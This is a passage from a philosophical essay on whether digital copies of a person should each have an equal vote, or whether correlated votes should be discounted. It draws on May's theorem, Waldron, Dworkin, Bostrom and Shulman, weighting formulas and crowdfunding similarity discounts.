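Suppose the flood-defence town lets the woman who was copied a thousand times cast 1,001 votes, and tells her copies to stay at home. The day after the copying, the result would be the same as if they had all voted. But her copies would have good reason to object. Nobody would have asked for their views, so the town would not have shown them the respect that Waldron describes. They would have to trust someone else to look after their interests, and she would have authority over them that they did not have over her. If one of them changed her mind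 about the marsh, she could not vote for her new view. If all 1,001 shared a single vote instead, they would be equal to one another, but each would have less say than the town's other residents.

Correlation would matter if equal standing depended on how much a person's judgment adds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow Rawls in denying that it does. Rawls treats the capacities that make someone a person as a "range property", which everyone above a minimum has equally, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it. A brilliant judge of policy and a barely competent one therefore have the same standing. *New in Draft* asks whether a duplicate who runs at a hundredth of human speed should have a hundredth of a vote. By the same reasoning, speed should not reduce the duplicate's vote, since a human who sleeps twelve hours a day has as many votes as one who sleeps six.

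Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think it would be insulting to make people pass a test of their capacity for justice before admitting them as citizens, even if nearly everyone passed. A test of independence seems open to the same objection. To find out how far a copy's judgment differed from her original's, officials would have to examine how she thinks or record how she votes.

These arguments apply to voters, not to everyone who takes part in a collective decision. Waldron doubts that political equality can explain why unelected judges settle cases by majority vote. Judges decide on behalf of other people, and nobody has a right to be one. If a president filled all nine seats on the US Supreme Court with copies of one lawyer, critics could object that the court had only one legal mind, and the copies could not reply that this objection denied them equal citizenship. Similarly, a copy's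 right to vote is no reason to put her on a jury with eleven other copies of the same person.

### Counting ballots without names

The mathematician Kenneth May made part of this idea precise in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). Suppose that $n$ people choose between a wall and a marsh. Let $d_i$ be 1 if voter $i$ chooses the wall, −1 if she chooses the marsh, and 0 if she abstains. A voting rule takes all these votes and returns 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. May requires a result for every possible set of votes and adds three other conditions:

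- **Anonymity:** if two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every vote for the wall becomes a vote for the marsh and vice versa, the result reverses too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if the wall is tied or winning, and one voter changes her vote in its favour, the wall wins.

May proved that only simple majority decision satisfies all of these conditions, so the result must be the sign of $\sum_i d_i$. Anonymity implies that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Neutrality then implies that equal numbers produce a tie. Positive responsiveness implies that one extra vote breaks the tie and that further votes for the same side keep it ahead.

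A rule that makes copies share a vote violates anonymity. Suppose three copies have a third of a vote each and two other residents have one vote each. If the copies choose the wall and the other two residents choose the marsh, the marsh wins by 2 to 1. If one copy and the other two residents choose the wall, and the remaining copies choose the marsh, the wall wins by 2⅓ to ⅔. In both cases three people favour the wall and two favour the marsh, so the result depends on who favours each option, which anonymity rules out.

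Anonymity alone does not require majority decision. The constitution of Nebraska, which Waldron discusses, requires five of the state's seven supreme court judges to agree before the court can strike down a statute. The rule is anonymous because any five judges will do, but it is not neutral because it favours upholding the statute.

Political equality also requires more than anonymity. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that majority rule satisfies a set of formal conditions of equality, but that these conditions ignore the power that comes from numbers and so can't explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. Requiring separate majorities of human and digital residents might protect such a minority, but it would violate anonymity because officials would have to know which group each voter belonged to. Someone who accepts separate majorities for the sake of equality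 can't reject shared votes for copies just because they violate anonymity too. She can still argue that shared votes take power from people because of how they were made, whereas separate majorities protect people who would otherwise have no power.

May's theorem also takes the list of voters as given. It implies that a copy on the list must count as much as any other voter, but not that copies belong on the list.

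### What a majority of copies may decide

A person can have a right to an equal vote without having a right to the outcome they vote for. *Waldron on Democracy* contains Waldron's remark that "any old bunch of people" may not impose a decision on others just because more of them favour it. He thinks majority decision makes moral sense only under certain conditions, including free speech and freedom of association.

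Dworkin goes further and denies that majority decision is intrinsically fair. In his example, a lifeboat will sink unless one passenger goes overboard. Drawing lots would be fair, but a vote would doom whoever was least popular. In *A Majority in the Lifeboat* (2010), Waldron agrees that the passengers should not vote on a victim. But they might disagree about whether to draw lots or, say, sacrifice whoever is least likely to survive anyway. Waldron sees nothing silly or oppressive in settling that disagreement by a vote, which is roughly what a legislature does when it passes a general law.

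Copies make this reply less reassuring. Suppose six of the ten passengers are copies of one healthy woman. If they vote to sacrifice the least healthy passenger, they are voting for a general principle that they know will never select any of them. Ordinary majorities can do this too, though their members usually differ in enough ways that a harsh law will hurt some of them. A majority whose members have more in common can more easily write a general law that harms only other people.

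This is a reason to worry about correlation whether or not the copies' judgments are accurate. It supports constitutional limits on what any majority may do, and perhaps a requirement to draw lots in cases like the lifeboat. But it is not a reason to give the six copies fewer votes, because the four other passengers could then impose a principle that suited them.

### Does it matter how a voter came to exist?

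According to two principles proposed by Bostrom and Shulman, beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of how they came into existence or what substrate (material) they run on. An emulated woman would therefore have the same status as a biological woman with the same mind, and a copy made yesterday would have the same status as her original.

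Rights-based accounts have possible exceptions, but these do little to lower a copy's standing. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can affect moral status, so a pet or a baby can matter more than its capacities alone would justify. But she also holds that certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status by themselves. A copy with an ordinary adult mind would have those capacities even before she met anyone.

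Equal status does not always require equal treatment, as Bostrom and Shulman say. If a hospital has one dose of a lifesaving drug and two patients who need it, it may give the dose to the younger one because she has more life to gain, although both matter equally. The older patient can accept that the hospital still regards her as an equal. Unequal votes are harder to justify in this way because, on Christiano's and Kolodny's accounts, an equal vote is part of what it means for a society to treat people as equals. Assuring someone of their equal status therefore does not make up for giving them half a vote.

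That is a problem for Bostrom and Shulman's exception for illegal mass replication, in which the law might limit the copies' political power for practical reasons. They do not say that these copies matter less.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar policy in *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972). Louisiana had given a dead man's legitimate children priority over his illegitimate ones in claiming compensation for his death. The Court objected that a child is not responsible for his birth, and that penalizing him is an unjust and ineffective way to deter his parents. The exception for copies would probably be a more effective deterrent. Few people consider compensation law when deciding whether to have children, but someone who would make a million copies to win an election has no reason to do so if the copies can't vote.

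Permanently denying illegal copies the vote is no fairer to them, though, and it could backfire if their maker wants something other than votes. An employer might prefer workers who cannot vote for a higher minimum wage, and the ban would make illegal copies more attractive to such an employer. Bostrom and Shulman say the most important purpose of their principles is to keep digital minds from becoming an abused subordinate caste, and a permanent ban could help create one.

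### Who belongs in the electorate?

Under the principles, a copy has the same status as her original, but they don't specify what entitles either of them to vote. The political theorists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg examine this question in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), starting with two popular principles. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The all-subjected principle holds that everyone who is subject to the law should have a say in making it. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither principle is complete until it specifies what kind of being can have the relevant interests or be subject to law in the relevant way.

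Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg distinguish two versions of the all-subjected principle. The less demanding version requires only legal personality, meaning that the law recognizes a being as having rights or duties. Legislatures can grant this to almost anything, and some legal systems have granted it to rivers. The more demanding version also requires that a being be able to comply with the law and recognize its authority as legitimate. That takes moral judgment, and Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg doubt that artificial systems will ever have enough of it.

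The all-affected principle needs a different restriction, and Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg prefer to limit it to beings capable of conscious experience. Some limit is needed because even a virus has interests in the thin sense that some things help it do what it is organized to do, but nobody thinks it should vote. Limiting the principle to beings who can plan their own lives would imply that young children's interests don't deserve political concern. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that a plausible account must combine a requirement like theirs with one about agency, since a being might be able to suffer without being able to take part in politics, or the reverse.

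Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would reject the requirement of consciousness, because they think a system that felt nothing could still be a person. But this dispute doesn't distinguish a copy from her original. If the original is conscious, follows the law and can judge its legitimacy, the same is true of an exact copy. None of the conditions concerns how often a voter agrees with anyone else. Each copy is also subject to the law separately, since the police can arrest one for a crime without arresting the others.

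Duration may matter more. Tourists must obey local laws and can suffer from bad ones, yet few people think they should vote in a country they are visiting for a week. A copy made on Monday and due to be merged with her original on Friday is in some ways like a tourist. A residence requirement could exclude her for the same reason, provided it applied to human newcomers too.

### Minds that split and merge

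The arguments for equal votes assume that we can count the people who would get them. Schwitzgebel argues that systems of individual rights need stable, countable persons, and that beings who could split before an election and merge after it, which he calls "fission-fusion monsters", would not meet this need. The town could not apply a rule to treat persons as equals if nobody could say how many persons there were.

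Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the number of conscious subjects need not always be a determinate whole number, so it may be indeterminate rather than just hard to discover. That would help explain why Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open how many votes such a being should have.

David Lewis argued in *Survival and Identity* (1976) that if one person will later divide into two, two people were there all along and shared a body until the split. He compared them to two roads that run together for a stretch. Someone crossing there crosses only one road, and Lewis thought we could count the two people as one while they share a body. An election official could follow Lewis and count the separate minds present on polling day, but a mind could exploit that rule by splitting before the vote.

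The official could instead count over the whole period that the election governs. Suppose a mind divides into a thousand for one day of a four-year term and is a single mind on the other 1,460 days. On average it is about 1.7 minds, so it would have a claim to one or two votes, not a thousand. This seems closer to what should matter in law, because the thousand parts would not live separately under the government they elected. Yet a human who expects to die the day after the election still gets a full vote. The cases differ, though, because she is clearly a person, while it is less clear that the mind's temporary parts are separate persons.

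On Rawls's view, a person exercises her sense of justice and pursues her idea of a good life over a complete life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that something lasting only a few minutes might be conscious, but that it is much less clear that it could be a person. If they are right, parts that come into existence only to cast a ballot may have no claim to separate votes. This reasoning does not apply to copies who separate permanently. Shriya-1 in the laboratory and Shriya-2 at home are easy to count, however alike they are on their first day.

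The problem of counting therefore gives a society a reason to require that voters be separate for some minimum time, or to register a mind as one voter if it keeps dividing and merging. It does not justify reducing the votes of copies who live as distinct people.

### The power of someone who makes voters

People who each have one vote can still have very unequal power. In *What Is Equality? Part 4: Political Equality* (1987), Dworkin distinguishes a person's impact, which is the difference she can make through her own vote alone, from her influence, which also includes the difference she can make by leading or persuading others to vote as she does. If a popular broadcaster and a hermit each have one vote, they have the same impact, but the broadcaster has far more influence.

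Suppose the wall contractor lives in a town with 2,000 other voters, who all vote at random. His vote decides the result about 1.8% of the time. He builds a thousand minds who vote for whatever he recommends. He and the other 2,000 voters still have one vote each, but he now decides virtually every election, because the others will almost never give either side a lead of more than a thousand.

Dworkin does not think a democracy should try to make influence equal. Some people have more because they know more, argue better or have earned their neighbours' trust, and a society could prevent this only by discouraging people from persuading each other. When rich people have more influence, he thinks the injustice is usually that they have too much wealth. So the contractor might reply that he simply has a lot of influence.

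But influence counts as persuasion only if the listener can refuse it. The broadcaster's listeners can switch her off, whereas the contractor built his voters never to ignore him. His control over them is much more like having 1,001 votes of his own, which Dworkin's acceptance of unequal influence would not cover. Kolodny's account explains well why the other residents object. One man now stands above them all, which is different from being outvoted by a majority, as everyone sometimes is.

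This complaint does not apply to every bloc of copies, because copies' votes can be highly correlated without anyone gaining power over anyone else. Shriya-1 can predict how Shriya-2 will vote on the day after the duplication, but she can't control that vote. If Shriya-1 changes her mind on the way to the polls, that won't change Shriya-2's vote. The construction firm that copied an engineer a million times to build bridges may have changed the result of an election without being able to choose it.

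Loyalty to a policy also differs from loyalty to a person. If the contractor's minds always support a sea wall, he exercised his power over the vote once, when he built them, and he can't redirect their votes if he starts working on marshes instead. If the minds support whatever he recommends, he keeps that power for as long as they do. The objection is stronger in the second case, although the votes could be perfectly correlated in both.

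Residents can reasonably resent that somebody else controls the new votes. It isn't enough to complain that new voters make everyone else's vote a smaller share of the total, because births and immigration do this too.

### Discount the copies or restrict their makers?

When one person controls a bloc of minds, the minds' claim to vote conflicts with the other residents' claim not to be ruled by the minds' maker. Both claims rest on equality. The town can satisfy both by forbidding the minds' creation before anyone builds them. No one loses a vote under such a law, since minds that never exist cannot be anyone's inferiors.

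A restriction on copying limits what existing digital persons may do, and it could treat them unequally if humans remained free to have as many children as they liked. Bostrom and Shulman reply that reproductive freedom must be adapted for beings who can copy themselves quickly, much as campaign finance laws limit what billionaires may spend on political speech. The comparison fits Dworkin's distinction well, because such laws leave the billionaire's vote intact and restrict only how he can multiply its effect. The town could also apply one limit to everyone, such as a maximum number of new citizens per parent in each decade, which few humans would ever reach.

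*New in Draft* suggests a Policy of Humanlike Design, under which makers would design AI systems to reproduce with burdens and delays like those humans face, so that they fit into existing institutions. The town would then not have to police every act of copying. But the minds themselves might find the policy needlessly restrictive, and somebody would have to enforce it on makers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the more basic question of whether we should create artificial persons at all. They insist that if such persons do exist, everyone must respect them.

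Restrictions on copying will sometimes fail, and a town may find a thousand illegal copies already living there. If nobody controls the copies, the rights-based accounts give the town little reason to treat them differently from other new residents. The town can punish whoever made them and apply the same waiting period it applies to immigrants. The waiting period would keep the maker from winning the election he had in mind, and the copies would have full votes once it ended.

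A waiting period does not help if the copies obey their maker, because they will still obey him when it ends. Suspending their votes until he loses that control would protect the other residents, and the justification would be his power over the copies, not how closely their votes agree. But Chile gave its farm workers a secret ballot instead of taking their votes away. A town that suspended the copies' votes without trying to free them from their loyalty would be punishing them for its own failure to stop their maker.

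Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention a more drastic possibility, in which humans and artificial persons live under separate constitutions and deal with each other as two peoples, somewhat as nations do. Copies could then never outvote humans on human affairs, and each person could have an equal vote within her own people. That might work for schools or marriage law, but it would not settle whether to build the wall or restore the marsh, because both peoples would live on the same coast and would still have to decide how many votes each should have.

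## Should votes be discounted for correlation?

A town could let all the copies vote but count similar votes for less. Rights-based accounts give a strong reason against this. But someone who cares mainly about the quality of decisions might accept unequal votes if they improved decisions enough and officials could tell whose votes to discount.

### The best weights

There is a simple formula for the best weights when voters are independent and each option is equally likely to be the better one. A vote from someone with competence $p$ multiplies the odds of the option she chooses by $p/(1-p)$. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying odds, so the option with the better odds always wins if each vote has the weight

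$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, illustrate it with a group of five, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. The group is right 90% of the time if one of the best two decides alone, 87.7% with equal votes, and 92.7% with the best weights. Those weights count each of the two strongest members about 5.4 times as much as a weaker one, so the two decide whenever they agree, and the other three break ties.

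Shapley and Grofman also consider voters in blocs, with votes correlated within each bloc but not between blocs. They recommend combining the votes within each bloc in the best way, then treating the bloc as one voter. With identical copies, one vote reveals all the others. If the copies have a competence of 0.7 and each human has a competence of 0.55, the bloc should therefore count as much as 4.2 humans (0.847/0.201), whether it has ten members or a million. In the mixed electorate where 200 such copies reduced the accuracy of 1,001 independent humans from 99.9% to 70%, giving the bloc this weight would restore accuracy to 99.9%.

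The formula also weights votes by how reliably they track the facts. The copied mind would have 4.2 votes if it had no copies. Minds who support the wall whatever the facts would have no votes. A voter who was right only 40% of the time would have a negative weight, so her vote for the wall would count as a vote for the marsh.

A defender of discounts could still leave human votes equal and discount only blocs. Shapley and Grofman remark that simple majority rule may be close to the best rule in large groups. Ignoring differences in competence among a thousand independent voters usually lowers accuracy only slightly, but failing to account for a large bloc can lower it a lot.

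But humans who share errors are a kind of bloc too. In an earlier example, misleading public information limited a majority of 1,001 humans to 75% accuracy. The same formula gives them the combined weight of only about 5.5 independent humans, while a copied mind that is right 85% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, gets the weight of 8.6. The best rule would then let the copied mind decide every election by itself, a result that few people who want to discount copies would welcome.

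With some kinds of dependence, no set of weights gives the best voting rule. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. Suppose the other two are each right 90% of the time, independently. If all three agree, they must be wrong. Majority rule is right 81% of the time, while a rule that follows a majority of two but rejects a unanimous vote is right 82% of the time, though hardly anyone would want to use it in an election.

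### Ways to discount similar voters

Several proposals discount voters for being similar, regardless of their competence. One, from an online discussion of democracy among emulated minds, measures similarity by compressibility. Two unrelated minds take up twice as much storage as one, but an exact copy adds almost nothing, because a computer can store it as an instruction to repeat the first. Suppose a thousand copies each consist of 100 units of data, 99 of which they all share. Together they take up 1,099 units, about as much as 11 unrelated minds, so they might get 11 votes in total. This would also remove an incentive to make minds simpler, because if every mind had a full vote, a faction could get more votes from the same computers by creating smaller minds.

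Other proposals come from crowdfunding. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose a scheme now known as quadratic funding, which adds a subsidy to donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If ten people give $1 each, the project gets $100, of which $90 is subsidy, but if one person gives $10, it gets no subsidy. A donor who splits her $10 among ten accounts can therefore get the project a $90 subsidy it should not have.

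To limit this, Buterin (2019), in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, treats the subsidy as a sum over pairs of donors. Two people who each give $1 to a project normally add $2 of subsidy. Buterin multiplies this by

$$\frac{M}{M+T},$$

where $T$ measures how much the pair have given to the same projects and $M$ is an adjustable amount of money. Let $M$ be $10. If the pair each give $1 to a single project, it gets a subsidy of $1.82. If they each give $1 to thirty projects, each project gets only $0.50, and however much they give, they can never generate more than $20 in total. But a thousand copies form almost half a million pairs, so their combined limit would be nearly $10 million. The rule limits what each pair can gain without limiting the number of pairs.

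One participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal suggests a similar rule for voting: the more closely two people's votes matched in past polls, the less influence they would have in the next one.

*Decentralized Society* (Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin, 2022) instead proposes giving less weight to voters whose public records show similar affiliations, such as employers and schools. It argues that such voters are more likely to be one person with many accounts and, if they are not, more likely to share an error or a bias. Its correlation score is the fraction of one person's affiliations that another person shares. One version of the discount adds co-workers' gifts together before taking the square root. A thousand copies who worked together and gave $1 each would then count as about 32 separate donors ($\sqrt{1000}$).

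In another version, each person's gift counts for less if other people already act partly on her behalf. In an example from Ohlhaver and colleagues, Abdu shares one affiliation with Shou and another with Belle, while Shou and Belle share none. With the strengths of connection they assume, Abdu's gift counts least because Abdu is connected to both of the others. The formula counts 4/11 of Abdu's gift, 9/11 of Belle's and 10/11 of Shou's.

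Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, offer a more general method. They represent items as points in space and draw a ball of the same radius around each. Wherever balls overlap, the points at their centres share that region equally, and a point's weight is its share of the total volume. Suppose voters are points on a line and each ball extends one unit in both directions. A voter far from everyone else has two units to herself. Two near-copies 0.2 units apart cover 2.2 units together, so they get 1.1 each, or 0.55 of a normal vote. If a thousand more copies were added between those two points, the whole group would still cover only 2.2 units and have 1.1 votes in total.

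This method has some appeal because everyone keeps some weight, near-duplicates have nearly equal weights, and adding a copy hardly affects voters who are very different from it. But Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed it for combining the tests in a benchmark, where several similar tests can give one skill too much influence. They contrast this with ordinary voting, where they consider equal treatment essential. They also leave users to decide how to measure distance, which would be the hardest part of applying the method to voters.

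| Rule | Combined weight of 1,000 recent copies in these examples |
|---|---|
| One vote each | 1,000 |
| Shared square root | 32 |
| Compressibility | 11 |
| Best weight (competence 0.7, among independent humans with 0.55) | 4.2 |
| Overlapping balls | 1.1 |

The exact figures depend on the examples, but the rules would often give different results because they measure different things. Only the best weight depends on how often the copies are right.

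### Agreement is not dependence

A rule that discounts votes based on past agreement would often discount the wrong people. Two independent voters who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of questions. Two voters who are each right 55% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, agree on only about 55%. The first pair provides much more information, but the rule would discount it more heavily. It would discount voters who tossed coins even less than the second pair, because they would agree only half the time.

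The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used a similarity discount, which Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) designed and describe in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. It groups donors by the projects they give to and subsidizes a project only when members of different groups support it. After it was introduced in late 2023, 32 of 38 funding rounds used it, alone or blended with the older formula, and distributed about $4 million. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. All eight thought it distributed money better than the older formula, which most of them had criticized for favouring popular projects. But one complained that it penalized donors for agreeing when they had seen the same projects succeed and independently decided to support them.

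To tell shared errors from shared competence, officials would need to know which votes were wrong. Shapley and Grofman suggest three ways to judge competence, but none works well for copies in an election. The first is to check a voter's record of predictions, but elections rarely reveal how the losing option would have turned out. The second is to ask voters to rate each other, but copies would probably rate each other highly because they reason alike. The third is to define the correct choice as the one an infinitely large electorate would make, which would make one woman's opinion correct by definition if most of that electorate were her copies.

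Officials could instead give voters a test with known answers, as researchers have done with AI models, and measure how often they make the same mistakes, which would be better than counting how often they agree. However, voters who make similar mistakes on the test may make different ones about election issues such as taxes. Voters who knew the test's purpose could also get a few answers wrong at random to appear independent.

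### Disguised copies and secret ballots

A maker can disguise copies without changing how they vote. The online discussion that proposed compressibility notes that a maker can keep the traits that matter to the cause and randomly vary others, such as each copy's favourite colour. If the maker of the thousand copies gives each one another 100 units of random memories, which cannot be compressed, the copies take up about as much storage as 505 unrelated minds of the same size. Their combined weight then rises from 11 votes to about 505. The overlapping balls have the same weakness if irrelevant traits count towards distance, because a maker can use those traits to move every copy more than two radii from the others and get a full vote for each.

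Officials could try to measure only the traits that affect votes, but they would need to know which ones do, and a maker could keep looking for traits they had missed. Even a rule made in good faith can encourage disguise. One of the Gitcoin managers noted with approval that a donor might have to give to five projects to attract a subsidy. That may be a good way to raise money, but a bloc could similarly cast varied votes in unimportant elections to protect its weight in an important one. The copies most likely to lose voting weight would then be people like the thousand engineers, whose maker never planned to influence an election and had no reason to disguise them.

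Measuring agreement would also threaten the secret ballot, because officials would have to link each voter to her past votes. Encryption might let them calculate the weights without reading anyone's ballot, but the weights could still reveal how people voted. If the votes of all but one of a maker's minds lost weight after an election, he would have good reason to suspect that mind of disobeying him. He could then punish or replace it, which a secret ballot is supposed to prevent.

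Basing the discount on shared affiliations would not require inspecting ballots, but voters would have to make their memberships public, including membership of a church or party that their employer dislikes. Ohlhaver and colleagues list the conflict between privacy and correlation discounts among their unsolved problems. They also ask how such discounts would affect incentives to acquire affiliations. For instance, a voter could increase the weight of her vote by leaving a union that many of her neighbours belong to.

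### Families, unions and churches

A general rule that discounts correlated votes would also apply to humans. Suppose a town has a religious minority of 1,000 people whose votes have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, and 2,000 other residents whose votes have a pairwise correlation of 0.01. If the town weighted each group by its effective number of votes, the minority would have about 10 votes and the others about 95. The minority's share of the total would fall from a third to about 9%. It would lose most of its voting power because its members vote together, even if they do so to protect their schools.

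A participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal raised a similar objection about people who support every measure against climate change. Another replied that the answer depends on whether the voters are "pain sensors" or "decision makers". If the question is what to do, a million people who say that something should be done add nothing to one person who says so. But the objection still applies where people vote to report harm, since a million people in pain is worse than one.

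The main defence in that discussion is that penalizing "tribes" is a benefit. Close-knit groups can already cooperate through social pressure or local taxes, so they need less help from a subsidy, which leaves more money for projects that unite people who rarely cooperate. This is a good argument about subsidies but a much weaker one about elections, because a vote is not a reward for cooperating. A family can organize its own sandbag filling without the town's help, but it still needs votes to influence where the town builds its wall.

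A more promising reply is to discount votes only when the voters were copied from the same person. Officials would keep a register of who was copied from whom, and each copy's vote would count for less than one. Members of families, unions and churches would keep their full votes, ballots could stay secret, and random changes to a copy's memories would not affect the weight of its vote. That weight could also rise gradually to a full vote as the copies spent time apart.

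This avoids most measurement problems because it no longer measures dependence. It might still reduce the votes of copies who parted forty years ago and now disagree about everything, while leaving congregations that always vote alike at full weight. A narrow definition of common manufacture would also miss a million minds built separately to support one party. A broader definition, covering all minds from the same company, would discount many that had little in common. It might not pick out the most similar minds either, since Kohli found that AI models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families. The town would also be giving some people smaller votes because of how they came to exist, which needs a better justification than a rough guess about their errors.

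Discounts are much easier to defend when the votes are only advice. Shapley and Grofman think their weights are especially suited to combining the opinions of experts, and nobody has a right to equal influence on an expert panel. If the town polls its residents before choosing which flood defence to study, an official can count the copies' thousand answers as little more than one. The copies' ballots in the later election could still count in full.

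### Making copies more independent

Discounting the copies' votes reduces the harm from their shared errors, but the town gains little from their thinking. If the copies became more independent, they could help the town make better decisions.

For example, suppose 101 independent humans, each right 55% of the time, share a town with 900 exact copies of an equally competent mind. With equal votes, the town follows the copies and is right 55% of the time. If the copies share one vote, the town is right about 84% of the time, as it would be without them. If the copies were fully independent, it would be right 99.9% of the time. But if each copy kept its original's opinion on half of all questions, the copies would still outvote the humans whenever that opinion was wrong, and the town would be right only 55% of the time. In the short run, making the copies more independent is therefore a poor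 substitute for discounting their votes, although full independence would give a better result.

The most direct way to make copies more independent is to give them separate information. One copy could study tide records while another visits restored marshes and a third reads about failed sea walls. They should write down their conclusions before they meet, so that the first speaker does not influence the rest. Discussion afterwards would make their views more alike again, but each copy would have something new to tell the others.

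This may be worthwhile even if specializing makes each copy less accurate by herself. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, a study of group forecasts, shows that in large groups the diversity of the forecasts trades off linearly with the forecasters' accuracy. A small example illustrates why diversity can compensate for individual error. Suppose the highest tide of the decade will be 4 metres. Two copies who both predict 4.5 metres have an average that is off by half a metre. Two others who predict 3 and 5 metres are each off by a full metre, but their average is exactly right. In general,

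$$(\text{error of the average})^2 = \text{average squared error} - \text{variance of the forecasts}.$$

Random noise doesn't help, because on average it adds as much to the first term on the right as to the second. The copies need different information or methods, so that some guess too high and others too low. The formula applies to averages of numbers and doesn't carry over directly to majority votes, but in a vote, too, other copies must be able to correct one copy's mistake.

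More varied lives would help for the same reason. The town could offer copies places in different schools and trades, and help them move away from the employer who made them. It should not order adult citizens to take particular jobs or read particular newspapers to make them better voters, since it would not do this to humans. It could, however, require makers to let each copy keep its memories, choose its own news sources, and earn money the maker does not control. Copies who depend on their maker for electricity also need a guarantee that he can't switch them off for disagreeing with him.

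Copies need these protections to lead lives of their own, so the protections have value even if they change no votes. But they would not remove every shared error, and some copies would examine the evidence separately and still agree, perhaps because they were right. The copies would keep their full votes, so people who feared being outvoted by them would still have to argue for a limit on how many copies anyone may make.
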